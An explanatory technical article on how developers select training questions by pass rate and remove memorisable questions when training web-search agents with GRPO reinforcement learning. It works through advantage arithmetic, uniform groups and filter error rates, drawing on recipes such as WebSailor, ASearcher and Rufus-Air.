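# Difficulty filtering and dynamic sampling of questions in reinforcement learning for web agents

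## Why does a question that every attempt solves, or none solves, teach the agent nothing?

A web agent, such as OpenAI's Deep Research, is a language model that answers a question by searching and reading web pages over several turns. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same question several times, a grader scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If every attempt earns the same score, none is better or worse than the others, so the model learns nothing from them and the searching and reading are wasted. Difficulty filtering reduces this waste by choosing training questions according to how often the agent already solves them. Some of the chosen questions will still produce attempts with identical scores, and dynamic sampling replaces those questions during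 training.

### The agent and its reward

Most openly documented web agents follow the ReAct format, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation and repeats the cycle. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent three actions. A search returns the titles and snippets of the top ten results. A visit opens a page and returns a summary, which a separate model writes based on the agent's stated goal. The third action, answering, ends the attempt. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) keeps the same tools for an agent built at Alibaba, while *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, adds a Python interpreter for arithmetic and dates. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first thought to the final answer.

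In one of WebSailor's training questions, shortened here, the agent must name a scientific chronology of past environmental conditions that ends in the year the writer of an early Christian hymn died, around the middle of the fifth century. The reference answer is "Estimated Tree-Ring Chronology: 300-450 A.D." The agent has to identify the writer, settle on a year of death and then find a dataset that ends in that year, and the question supplies none of the intermediate names.

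The reward depends almost entirely on the final answer. A second language model, called an LLM judge, decides whether that answer matches the reference. Wu and colleagues chose a judge because string matching is unreliable even for short answers. For example, "the tree-ring series for AD 300 to 450" is arguably right but would fail an exact match. In both WebDancer and WebSailor, the judge's verdict makes up 90% of the reward, and following the required format makes up the other 10%. Rufus-Air's judge can also award partial credit. The arithmetic below uses the simplest case, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A question's pass rate is the share of rollouts that answer it correctly. It depends on the model, tools and grader, so changing the search engine may change the pass rate.

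### The advantage within a group

A reward of 1 means little in isolation. If the agent nearly always solves a question, one more success is unremarkable, whereas a success on a question it nearly always fails is worth reinforcing. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, handles this by training a further network to predict the reward the model should expect, and Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, note that this network often doubles memory use. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without it. The current model (the policy, in the vocabulary of the field) produces a group of G rollouts for the same question, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

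advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training raises the probability of the text the model wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage. The basic method assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so the same value applies to the first search query and the final answer. The calculation excludes web pages and search results because the model did not write them.

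In a group of 8 rollouts with 3 correct, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. The advantages sum to zero across the group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with two-valued rewards, the advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, here √(5/3).

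These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts. Chang and colleagues use the sample standard deviation in their formula, which divides by one fewer and would give about +1.21 and −0.72 for the same group. Later examples use the population version unless a source uses the sample version.

If all 8 rollouts succeed, the mean is 1, every reward equals the mean, and every numerator is zero. If all 8 fail, the mean is 0 and every numerator is again zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard implementations, which set the advantage to zero in this case. It is also common to add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero too. Either way, the group doesn't push the policy toward or away from any rollout. A group whose rewards are all equal is a uniform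 group. The literature also calls such a group "degenerate", and some papers, such as *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), call the prompt behind it "zero-variance". A group with at least two different rewards is a mixed group.

The two kinds of uniform group are equally silent, but I would not call them equally empty of information, and neither does the literature.

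Eight successes show that the agent can already answer the question, but eight failures may differ greatly from one another. In the hymn question, one rollout might find the right writer and the right year and then run out of tool calls, while the other seven research the wrong man. A reward for the final answer gives all eight a zero. *TRCA* (2026), which deals with agents on long tasks, also notes that rollouts with identical outcomes may have behaved differently along the way, even though their outcomes cannot be used to rank them.

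A uniform group can still change the model slightly, even though its rewards contribute nothing to the update. The usual GRPO objective also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself, and this term does not vanish when the advantages do (*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, 2026). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect with 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. On those problems, the advantage signal disappeared and the KL penalty dominated the updates. Some recipes leave the penalty out, including the *DAPO* recipe for mathematical reasoning (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Rufus-Air keeps a small one for its search agent, so a uniform group there moves the model very slightly back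 towards its starting point.

Rewards with more than two values complicate the definition. Suppose 8 WebSailor rollouts all give wrong answers, and one of them also breaks the format. Seven rewards are 0.1 and one is 0, so the formula gives each correctly formatted wrong answer an advantage of about +0.38 and the badly formatted one −2.65. The agent can learn about formatting from this group, but not about search. Li and colleagues describe the groups they remove as those with a standard deviation of zero, and explain this as all answers being right or all being wrong. This group meets the second condition but not the first.

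### How often a group is uniform

Let p be the pass rate of a question, and suppose the rollouts are independent. The chance that all G succeed is p multiplied by itself G times, and the chance that all G fail is the same with 1 − p. The two events cannot happen together, so the chance of a uniform group is their sum:

P(uniform) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | Uniform groups, G = 8 | Uniform groups, G = 16 |
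|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92.3% | 85.1% |

A group of eight attempts is rarely uniform when the pass rate is 50%. At 10% it is uniform nearly half the time, and at 1% it takes about thirteen groups, on average, to get one that is mixed. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses the same formula to define a threshold pass rate below which most groups are uniform, which is about 8% for groups of eight. Doubling the group size helps in the middle of the table, but it doubles the cost and does little for a question with a pass rate of 1%.

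The table also shows that whether all attempts in a group get the same result is partly a matter of chance. With a pass rate of 0.1, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 43% of the time, so eight failures suggest that a question is hard but don't prove that it is impossible.

The formula applies to one question at a time, and using it on the average pass rate of a whole training set can give a badly wrong result. If half the questions in a set have a pass rate of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the average is 0.5. The table gives 0.8% uniform groups for that rate, but the true figure is 92%. Real question sets do seem to have many questions near the extremes. When Chang and colleagues ran their agent 8 times on each candidate question that had survived an earlier screening, it never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%, so nearly half the questions produced uniform groups.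 No single pass rate could produce both figures, since the first requires a rate of about 0.21 and the second about 0.87. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a training run with binary rewards in which 69% of 800 groups were uniform, most of them because every rollout had failed.

### Why the waste costs more on the web

In DAPO's mathematics training, a rollout is a single text of at most 20,480 tokens and a simple rule checks the answer, so nothing outside the developer's own machines has to respond. By contrast, a WebSailor rollout may contain up to 30 tool calls. Rufus-Air allows up to 100 during training, within a budget of 128,000 tokens, and its successful rollouts late in the run had a median of about 25 calls.

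Every call has to wait for an external server. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) describes delays on the open web as heavy-tailed, meaning most searches return quickly but a few take very long, and a whole group of rollouts can end up waiting for those few. The problem is worst in synchronous training, where all rollouts in a batch must finish before the model updates. Li and colleagues stopped WebSailor's reinforcement learning after 50 steps, mainly because their synchronous setup was slow.

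Searches also cost money. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) puts the price of Google's search API at $5 per 1,000 queries and finds that external search is the main cost in the systems it covers. *OffSeeker* (2026) assumes a lower price of $1 per 1,000 and 15 searches per task. At 15 searches each, a group of eight rollouts makes 120 searches, which cost 12 cents at the lower price and 60 cents at Google's. A training step the size of Rufus-Air's, with 32 questions and 16 rollouts each, would make 7,680 searches and cost roughly $8 to $38. This estimate doesn't reflect what Chang and colleagues spent on Rufus-Air, because they trained with a cheaper internal search engine. These sums are modest for model training, and they exclude page reading, the judge and the hardware. For WebSailor, at least, time was a tighter limit than search fees.

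Resource-intensive rollouts also force small batches, in which uniform groups can leave few questions to learn from. DAPO uses 512 questions per training step, so if half the groups are uniform, 256 still contribute. Rufus-Air's search stage uses 32 questions per step, so the same proportion would leave 16.

### Shrinking batches

The best-known diagnosis of this problem came from Yu and colleagues in March 2025. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with 16 responses per question, and the share of questions for which all 16 were correct kept rising during training. Those questions still took up places in the batch but contributed nothing to the update, so the number of useful questions per batch kept falling. The combined gradient became smaller and more sensitive to noise.

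As the agent gets better at a fixed set of questions, it can learn less from them, because its attempts at a question more often all succeed. The table shows this pattern. If training raises the pass rate on a question from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that all eight attempts in its next group get the same result rises from under 1% to 43%.

Their diagnosis concerned questions that had become too easy, but web agents often start with questions that are too hard. Li and colleagues report that the initial reward on their hardest questions can be close to zero, which is one reason they fine-tune the model on about 2,000 successful examples before reinforcement learning. A set of web questions can therefore lose groups mostly to uniform failure early in training and increasingly to uniform success later.

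Before training, developers can estimate each question's pass rate with the agent's tools enabled and keep only questions within a chosen range, called the difficulty band. This makes uniform groups rarer at the start, but the estimates become outdated as the agent improves. During training, developers can replace any remaining uniform groups, either with new questions, as DAPO does, or with copies of mixed groups from the same batch, as WebSailor does.

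A closed-book filter also comes before training but has a different purpose. It removes questions the model can answer with its tools switched off. A question that the model recalls from memory half the time will almost always produce a mixed group, with nonzero advantages and a strong gradient. However, that gradient reinforces guessing, because a rollout that guesses correctly without searching earns the same final-answer reward as one that did the research.

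## How are questions selected by difficulty before training?

Developers estimate pass rates before training by running a model on every candidate question, usually 8 or 16 times, and counting the correct answers. Published recipes differ in which model they run, where the difficulty band ends, and whether it has a lower limit.

### The published procedures

Before training WebSailor with reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues remove only the questions that all 8 rollouts answer correctly. They keep the rest, including questions that no rollout solves. They don't report which model produced the rollouts or how many questions they removed, so it's hard to judge how much effect the filter had.

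Rufus-Air filters out questions that are too easy or too hard for the model. Chang and colleagues started with question-answer pairs from the public MiroVerse collection, then dropped questions that need images and whole subsets that a stand-in model almost never solved. A closed-book filter removed roughly a quarter of the remaining 36,614 candidates. The team then ran the model to be trained 8 times on each question left, with its tools enabled, and graded the answers with the same judge that later supplied the training reward. They kept questions with 1, 2 or 3 correct rollouts, which left about 2,200 questions, or 6% of the 36,614 candidates.

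The published figures don't fully explain that drop. Removing a quarter of the 36,614 questions leaves about 27,500. The agent never solved 15.5% of these and always solved 31.4%, about 12,900 in total. That leaves about 14,600 questions that should have had between 1 and 7 correct rollouts, but only 2,200 reached the final set. Either the other 12,400 all had 4 to 7 correct rollouts, or the description of the filter omits a step that removed some of them.

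They may all have had 4 to 7 correct, but the distribution would be odd. Each count from 1 to 3 would hold under 3% of the questions on average, and each count from 4 to 7 about 11%. If the 14,600 questions were spread evenly over the seven counts, about 6,200 would fall in the band, nearly three times the number Chang and colleagues report. They don't give the separate totals for 1 to 3 and 4 to 7 correct that would settle this.

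In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) used an already trained model to filter questions for ASearcher, a search agent from Tsinghua University and Ant Group. They started with 304,000 question-answer pairs from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two public datasets whose questions require combining several facts. After training a model on the whole collection by reinforcement learning, they sampled 16 responses to each question from that model. They dropped a question if no response was correct, if at least half were correct, or if the model found a correct answer with at most one search turn. About 16,000 questions, or 5%, remained, and they combined these with synthetic questions for training.

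The search-turn rule can exclude easy lookups that a pass-rate filter would keep. For example, an agent might answer a question correctly in only 4 of 16 attempts, a suitably hard pass rate, but use a single lookup each time it succeeds. The question would produce mixed groups of correct and incorrect attempts, but it would give the agent no practice in searching over several steps.

Two recipes from 2026 keep a question if a strong agent solves it at least once. *SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei Cloud, first has a baseline agent attempt each question several times with its tools. Questions that it solves in at most half of the attempts get priority, and a stronger agent then tries those. A question that the stronger agent solves stays even if the baseline agent never solved it. *REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also records the pass rate. It later removes questions that are too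 simple or too difficult when assembling the set for reinforcement learning, but the description of that step doesn't give the limits.

Both recipes generate their questions automatically, and some of the questions are faulty. When a strong agent answers a question correctly, this is evidence that the answer can be found. It is much weaker evidence that the less capable agent in training will produce a group with both successes and failures, because that agent may still fail every time.

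A dash in the table marks a figure that the description of the filter leaves out.

| Recipe | Model used for testing | Rollouts per question | Questions kept | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor, Li and colleagues | – | 8 | Fewer than 8 correct | – |
| ASearcher, Gao and colleagues | A model already trained on all the candidates | 16 | 1 to 7 correct, none of them with at most one search turn | 304,000 to 16,000 |
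| Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues | The model about to be trained | 8 | 1 to 3 correct | 36,614 to about 2,200, including the closed-book filter |
| *SearchArt* | A baseline agent, then a stronger one | – | Preferably at most half correct for the baseline agent; at least 1 correct for the stronger one | – |
| REDSearcher, Chu and colleagues | One strong agent | – | At least 1 correct, then neither too simple nor too difficult | – |

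This testing takes a lot of compute. ASearcher's filter needed about 4.9 million responses. Rufus-Air's filter ran 8 rollouts with tools on each of 27,500 questions, or about 220,000 rollouts in total. That is roughly ten times the 20,500 or so rollouts in the batches for the 40 training steps that followed.

Without the filter, uniform groups might have wasted about half of each batch, and the agent would have needed perhaps 40,000 rollouts to see the same number of mixed groups. By that estimate, the filter didn't save rollouts overall in a single run. It could do so over a much longer run, or if a developer reuses the selected questions across many experiments. Testing rollouts are also easier to schedule, since no weight update has to wait for them. But the number of rollouts used for testing suggests that saving rollouts isn't the only reason for filtering this strictly. The filter also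 determines which questions the agent learns from.

### One limit or two

If Chang and colleagues had applied WebSailor's rule to their own pool, they would have removed the 31.4% of questions that the agent always solved and kept the 15.5% that it never solved. These unsolved questions would have made up almost 23% of the remaining set, and most would have produced uniform failures at the start of training. Some would probably have become solvable as the agent improved, but a filter with a lower limit on the solve rate would remove them before then. WebSailor can tolerate more uniform groups than most recipes because it replaces them with copies of other groups during training.

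Removing only the questions whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong would have left 53% of the Rufus-Air pool. Chang and colleagues also discarded every question with 4 to 7 correct rollouts, and they call the questions they kept "hard but demonstrably solvable". Gao and colleagues likewise set their upper limit on the pass rate just below one half. Both teams wanted a harder training set, and a low upper limit produces one. Avoiding uniform groups doesn't require a limit this low, since questions with a pass rate near 0.5 produce the fewest of them.

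### A pass rate belongs to a model, a tool set and a grader

The same question can fall inside the difficulty band for one agent and outside it for another. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 the same browsing tools and tested both on three sets of questions. On WebDancer's training questions, o4-mini scored 90.2% and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to that, at 84.4%. On WebSailor's questions before filtering, they scored 47.3% and 38.9%, respectively. The gap was widest on BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, where o4-mini scored 26.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5%.

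A question's difficulty also depends on the agent's tools. Gao and colleagues tested one 14-billion-parameter version of ASearcher with a local search index of Wikipedia, then with live web search and a browser. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 64.8% to 80.8% on Bamboogle, a small set of multi-step questions, but fell from 55.9% to 50.5% on PopQA, which asks for single facts. Because the two results moved in opposite directions, a developer who changes the search engine needs to test the questions again and can't just shift the whole band up or down.

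Finally, the choice of grader can affect which questions a filter keeps. Gao and colleagues scored answers with both an LLM judge and F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. On the Natural Questions dataset, with the local index and 14-billion-parameter models, the earlier search agent Search-R1 scored higher than ASearcher by F1 (60.0 to 56.6), but ASearcher scored higher with the LLM judge (56.1 to 51.2). These scores are averages over the dataset, but a filter counts the individual judgments behind them.

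Rufus-Air's filter matches its training setup most closely, because it tested questions with the same model, tools and judge that the agent started training with. ASearcher's filter matches less closely, because its testing model had already trained on the same questions. A question it solved 6 times in 16 might be almost out of reach for a fresh model. Gao and colleagues describe one filtering model, but they trained agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and no single pass rate could be accurate for all three.

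### How far off are eight rollouts?

Even with the right model, tools and grader, 8 rollouts give only a rough estimate of a question's pass rate. If the agent solves a question exactly half the time, 8 rollouts have 256 equally likely outcomes, of which 92 contain one to three successes (8 with one, 28 with two and 56 with three). The question therefore has a 36% chance of landing in Rufus-Air's band of 1 to 3 correct, although its true pass rate is above the band.

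The next table gives the same calculation for other pass rates and for three of the filters. It assumes independent rollouts and leaves out ASearcher's search-turn rule.

| True pass rate | Kept by WebSailor (0 to 7 of 8) | Kept by ASearcher (1 to 7 of 16) | Kept by Rufus-Air (1 to 3 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 14.9% | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 81.5% | 56.5% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 96.3% | 78.6% |
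| 0.5 | 99.6% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| 0.75 | 90.0% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 57.0% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

WebSailor's rule is lenient. A question that the agent solves 90% of the time is more likely to be kept than dropped, because one failure in 8 rollouts is enough to keep it.

Running 16 rollouts per question makes it easier to tell which questions fall within a chosen range of pass rates, but it doesn't help with questions whose pass rate is right at the cutoff, which is 0.5 for ASearcher. For a pass rate near one half, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with 8 rollouts and 12.5 points with 16. Reducing it to 5 points would take 100 rollouts per question, which nobody is likely to pay for on the open web.

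These errors also change the make-up of the selected set. If a pool held 1,000 questions with a true pass rate of 0.25 and 4,000 with a true pass rate of 0.5, Rufus-Air's rule would keep about 790 of the harder questions and 1,440 of the easier ones. Almost two thirds of the selected questions would then be easier than their test results suggest. The effect is strongest when many more questions in the pool have pass rates just above the band than inside it. The published Rufus-Air figures would imply such a pool if no step is missing from them.

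That kind of error does little damage, because a question with a pass rate of 0.5 gives a mixed group nearly every time. Errors at the lower limit do more damage. A question with a pass rate of 0.01 has a 7.7% chance of entering Rufus-Air's band through a lucky success, and about 85% of its groups of 16 rollouts will then be uniform. The filter also rejects 43% of questions with a pass rate of 0.1 because their 8 rollouts happened to contain no successes. With the 16 rollouts used in training, such a question would have produced a mixed group more than 80% of the time.

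### How a band goes stale

A pass rate reflects the agent's ability at the time it is measured. Chang and colleagues tested their questions just before training, and over the next 40 steps the training reward and the pass rate on 200 held-out questions both rose. In one experiment with the settings they adopted, the held-out pass rate ranged from 55.8% to 64.8%.

The agent never trained on those held-out questions, so it can't have improved by remembering their answers. It had become better at searching, which makes unfamiliar questions easier too. A training question's difficulty score therefore goes out of date even if the agent hasn't seen the question yet. Rufus-Air's 40 batches of 32 questions could cover at most 1,280 of the 2,200 questions in the set, and a question that first came up near the end of the run already had an outdated score.

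This matters more when the band sits higher. Suppose training raises the pass rate of every question by 22 percentage points, about what ASearcher's 32-billion-parameter agent gained on xbench-DeepSearch, a benchmark of difficult searches. A question that started at 0.25 moves to 0.47, and its groups of 16 are still almost always mixed. A question that started at 0.75 moves to 0.97, and its share of uniform groups climbs from 1% to 61%. Real gains are less even, but the example gives a practical reason to choose a band below one half, since its questions can become easier and still be useful.

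ASearcher's filter has the opposite problem. Gao and colleagues measured difficulty on a model that had already finished training, so a new agent is likely to find the selected questions too hard at first and more suitable later. In either case, a fixed list can't adjust as the agent improves, so many recipes also check for uniform groups during training.

### Tool calls as a measure of difficulty

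Besides pass rate, another measure of difficulty is the number of tool calls a question takes. Some developers use it on the view that questions needing longer searches are harder. Li and colleagues use this count to compare datasets. More than half of the correct rollouts on WebDancer's training questions used only two tool calls, and almost none used more than ten. WebSailor's questions often took more than five, and some took more than twenty.

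In the second stage of training their 32-billion-parameter agent, Gao and colleagues keep only questions that need at least 5 tool calls. The agent's score on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, rose from 52.8 after the first stage to 58.7 after the second. The agent had also trained for longer by then, so the gain can't be attributed to the selection rule alone.

Tool calls and pass rate can easily give different rankings of question difficulty. Adding up figures from a dozen clearly labelled pages takes many calls, but a competent agent may get it right every time. A question with one misleading clue may take only three calls, yet the agent may fail it in most attempts. For a method that learns from differences in final-answer reward, only the pass rate indicates whether a group of attempts is likely to contain both correct and incorrect answers. The number of calls indicates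 what sort of behaviour a success would reinforce, so there is good reason to combine the two measures, as ASearcher's filter does with its search-turn rule.

A tool-call count, like a pass rate, depends on the agent as well as the question. During REDSearcher's reinforcement learning, the average number of calls fell from 100.6 to 90.1 while scores on the test benchmarks improved, though the questions hadn't become simpler. Chu and colleagues interpret this as the agent learning to avoid redundant searches. WebSailor, by contrast, sometimes makes many calls on easy questions, partly to check an answer it has already found.

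The meaning of a long search can also change during training. Early in Rufus-Air's run, only 24% of rollouts with more than 45 tool calls succeeded, so a high count was mostly a sign that the agent was lost. Later in the run, 43% succeeded. Li and colleagues count calls only in successful rollouts, which avoids mistaking aimless searching for difficulty but leaves questions with no successful rollouts without a count.

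Difficulty can also be estimated without running an agent. In REDSearcher, Chu and colleagues build each question from a graph of linked facts and measure how tightly the unknowns depend on one another. In a simple chain, the agent can work out one unknown at a time, but when the links form loops, it has to keep track of several candidates and check them against each other. They also consider the smallest number of documents that together contain all the necessary facts, because an elaborate question becomes easy if a single web page covers everything. These estimates can't account for what a particular agent already knows or what its search engine returns, so REDSearcher still tests the finished questions with an agent.

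The choice of difficulty measure matters less when the reward covers more than the final answer. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,000 questions by number of interaction turns rather than pass rate, and 800 of them had at least 100 turns. Many such questions would work poorly with a reward based only on the answer, since a small agent might fail all 8 rollouts and receive the same reward for each. But in *ABSeeker* a language model scores every step from 0 to 2, with extra credit for finding or confirming a useful clue. Eight rollouts that all end in a wrong answer will usually still differ in these scores, so the agent can learn from them.

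## How are questions that need no search removed?

A pass rate within the difficulty band doesn't show whether the agent searched for its correct answers or remembered them. To find the questions it can answer from memory, developers use a closed-book filter, in which they ask a model each question several times with its tools switched off.

A large share of correct answers can come from memory. In *HybridResearcher*, Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated questions meant to require both a database query and a web search. When they did this without special precautions, the model answered from memory, without running a substantive database query, in 79.5% of the attempts that ended in a correct answer.

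Some evidence also suggests that training without tools makes an agent worse at using them. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) describes a report-writing agent trained entirely without tools. When the agent was tested with tools, its score on one research benchmark rose at first and then fell, which the paper attributes to excessive reliance on memory. The effect is probably smaller for a web agent that can answer only a few of its training questions from memory.

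### The published filters

*DeepResearcher* (2025), which trained an agent on the live web, used an early version of the filter to address contamination, since the model had probably already seen many of the public questions and their answers. Before training the model, *DeepResearcher* sampled 10 responses to each question from it without search and dropped the question if any response contained the reference answer. The final set had 80,000 questions, three quarters of which require combining several facts.

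For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues ran 8 rollouts per question with tools disabled and removed the question if any rollout was correct. This eliminated roughly a quarter of their 36,614 candidates. They filtered this way before testing difficulty with tools, which is a sensible order because answering from memory involves no waiting for search engines. Removing about 9,000 questions early avoided about 73,000 rollouts with tools.

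Gao and colleagues applied a closed-book filter to ASearcher's synthetic questions. They started with 14,107 simple questions and had a language model rewrite each one repeatedly, adding facts or making details vaguer. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, then tried each rewritten question several times without searching, and the team removed those it could answer correctly. Of about 134,000 generated questions, 25,624 remained. The filter accounts for only part of this drop, because the team also kept at most three versions of each original question, which alone limits the total to about 42,000.

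In *Harnessing Uncertainty*, Wang, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) built a deep-search training set partly from questions that the *DeepResearcher* team had collected and filtered. They sampled 5 direct answers per question from Doubao-Seed-1.6 (Thinking), ByteDance's reasoning model, and dropped the question if at least one was correct. They then gave the same model a search workflow and removed questions it consistently answered correctly in 8 attempts. About 17,000 questions remained.

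| Recipe | Model whose memory is tested | Answers per question | Question removed if | Model then trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearcher* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | Any response contains the reference answer | The same model |
| ASearcher's synthetic questions, Gao and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Several | The model can answer correctly | QwQ-32B, and smaller Qwen2.5 models |
| ByteDance's deep-search data, Wang and colleagues | Doubao-Seed-1.6 (Thinking) | 5 | Any answer is correct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
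| Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues | The model about to be trained | 8 | Any answer is correct | The same model |

### Whose memory does the filter test?

The filter should remove questions that the agent in training can answer without searching, but two of these recipes test the questions on a different model for at least some of their agents. The filter then removes any question that only the other model can answer without searching, and keeps any that only the agent can.

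Gao and colleagues' results for models answering without tools indicate roughly how large the mismatch is. On TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, an LLM judge accepted 75.8% of QwQ-32B's answers and 59.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's. QwQ-32B was therefore right and the smaller model wrong on at least 16% of the questions. Across seven datasets, the averages were 41.9% and 31.9%. A filter based on QwQ-32B would remove many questions from which a 7-billion-parameter agent could learn to search.

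General ability is a poor basis for choosing the outside model, because models that perform about equally well with tools can differ widely without them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests recent models on BrowseComp under both conditions, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts is correct. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.8%. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. As a closed-book filter with four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 would therefore remove more than twice as many BrowseComp questions as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

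Removing too many questions is usually less harmful than removing too few. A developer with a large pool can spare some questions, whereas removing too few leaves questions that let the model earn reward through recall. But a very strict filter raises the share of questions about obscure subjects and of questions with wrong reference answers. The latter survive because a model that knows the correct answer will not match a wrong reference. If 5% of a pool has wrong references and the filter removes only sound questions, the faulty share rises to 6.7% when the filter removes a quarter of the pool and to 25% when it removes 80%.

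The simplest solution is to test the model that is about to be trained, as Chang and colleagues do. They need that model loaded for the next filtering step anyway. A developer who wants to publish one dataset for many agents doesn't have this option, so a strong outside model is a reasonable compromise.

### How often does the "any of 8" rule make mistakes?

Let q be the chance that the model answers a question correctly without tools on a single attempt. If n attempts are independent, a rule that removes the question after any success has this chance of removing it:

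P(removed) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Chance of a correct answer without tools | Removed with 5 answers | Removed with 8 answers | Removed with 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| 0.05 | 22.6% | 33.7% | 40.1% |
| 0.1 | 41.0% | 57.0% | 65.1% |
| 0.25 | 76.3% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The rule reliably removes questions whose answers the model knows well. It makes mistakes on questions that the model gets right only occasionally, keeping some that don't need search and removing some that do.

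If a question has ten equally plausible answers and the model knows nothing about it, the model will guess correctly 10% of the time. Rufus-Air's rule then removes the question with a probability of 57%, although answering it requires a search. If the model has the answer in memory but produces it only 5% of the time, the rule keeps the question with a probability of 66%.

A question that an agent has only a 5% chance of answering from memory can still affect training. If the agent tried to answer from memory in all 16 rollouts of a group, it would have a 56% chance of at least one success. Chang and colleagues calculate that a single success among 16 gets an advantage of +3.75 under the usual formula, about 3.9 times that of a success when half the rollouts succeed. An agent with working tools will normally search in most of its rollouts, so 56% is an upper estimate of how often a group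 would include a success from recall.

The later difficulty test may not remove the question either. For example, the relevant page may have disappeared, so that the agent can answer only from memory and is right 5% of the time. Such a question would have a 66% chance of passing the closed-book filter and then a 34% chance of falling within Rufus-Air's band of 1 to 3 correct rollouts. About 22% of these questions would therefore enter the training set as hard but solvable search problems.

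Changing the number of attempts or the number of correct answers required reduces one error but increases the other. With 32 attempts per question, the rule would miss the half-forgotten answer only 19% of the time, but it would remove the ten-way guess 97% of the time. If the rule required at least two correct answers out of 8, it would remove the ten-way guess only 19% of the time, but it would miss the half-forgotten answer 94% of the time. No cutoff separates the two questions, because lucky guesses and remembered answers are counted the same way.

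### Questions with few possible answers

Lucky guesses matter most when there are few possible answers. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in 8 attempts, so the filter removes almost all such questions. If the model has to guess a month, the filter removes the question half the time. A model is unlikely to guess "Estimated Tree-Ring Chronology: 300-450 A.D.", the reference answer to the hymn question.

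The filter wrongly counts a guessed yes-or-no answer as knowledge, but removing the question is still right. An easily guessed answer is about as bad for training as a remembered one, because neither requires a search. Removing a question with ten possible answers is harder to justify, because an agent that searches properly would do far better than one that guesses.

Developers can often fix a question that needs no search by asking for something more specific. For example, they can ask which cities two film directors were born in, instead of whether both were born in the same city.

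The grading method also affects which questions are removed. *DeepResearcher* checks whether a response contains the reference answer, so a response that names several candidates counts as a success if one of them is right. A long response might also contain a short reference answer, such as "no" or "3", by accident. Both effects make the filter remove more questions than one that judges only the final answer.

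### Using wrong answers to check the reference

Gao and colleagues also use QwQ-32B's answers that don't match the expected answer. They make questions harder by removing details, for example by changing "Catskill Mountain Railroad" to "a historic mountain railway" and "1934" to "the early 1930s". Each change may allow a second answer to fit the description, so they check whether any of the mismatched answers could also be valid, which would mean that the question has no unique answer.

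This check also catches some questions that the closed-book filter misses. If a question has two valid answers and the model, answering from memory, gives the one that isn't in the reference, the grader marks it wrong and the filter keeps the question. During training, an agent that finds that same answer through careful research would get no reward.

The check can only consider answers that the model proposes. QwQ-32B won't propose an obscure alternative it has never encountered, even though an agent might find it on the web. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026), which introduces a test set for such research, widens the list by collecting candidates from several models at different levels of randomness. A verifier then checks each candidate against every condition in the question, without seeing the reference answer. *LiveBrowseComp* also uses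 several models to propose candidates, but human reviewers check them.

### Facts that a model can't remember

Another approach is to write questions about facts that are not in the model's training text. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions written by people, each depending on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model tested scored below 2% without tools. With tools, scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed similar effort on both.

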